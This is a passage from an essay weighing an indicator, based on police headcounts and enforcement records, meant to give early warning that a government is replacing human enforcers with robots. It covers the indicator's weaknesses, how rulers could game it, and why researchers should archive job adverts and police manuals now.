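The first objection to the indicator is this delay, because a small, loyal robot force could carry out a coup long before annual figures moved. Many of the governments that matter most also publish the least data. A ruler who knew about the indicator could defeat it by keeping idle enforcers on the payroll. In the invented country, keeping the 8,000 police who left would cost $480 million a year, about a fifth of the police budget, but it would also keep those armed and trained people content.

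Schroeder repeats the OECD's warning that people can easily misuse indicators to support policies they already want. A police union could cite a falling headcount as a threat to liberty whenever a city wanted to save money. A government could cite a steady headcount as proof that it still depended on its people, which would be worse because a steady headcount is weak evidence of that.

Still, tracking these measures takes little work because most of the figures already exist, and a positive reading more than doubles the probability that a state is shedding its need for enforcers. If checking one flagged country takes an analyst a month, then with the illustrative numbers, finding one true case takes about nine months. That seems worthwhile for early knowledge of something so hard to reverse. Many of the false alarms would also be worth knowing about, since a ruler who replaces police with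 foreign recruits or a private guard has escaped some of the same restraint.

The case for tracking these measures seems stronger the less people treat a negative reading as proof of safety. It is strongest for records that governments don't keep for long. Job adverts disappear when the post is filled, and police manuals disappear when a new edition replaces them. Researchers who want to compare a force in 2035 with the same force today need to save both now.
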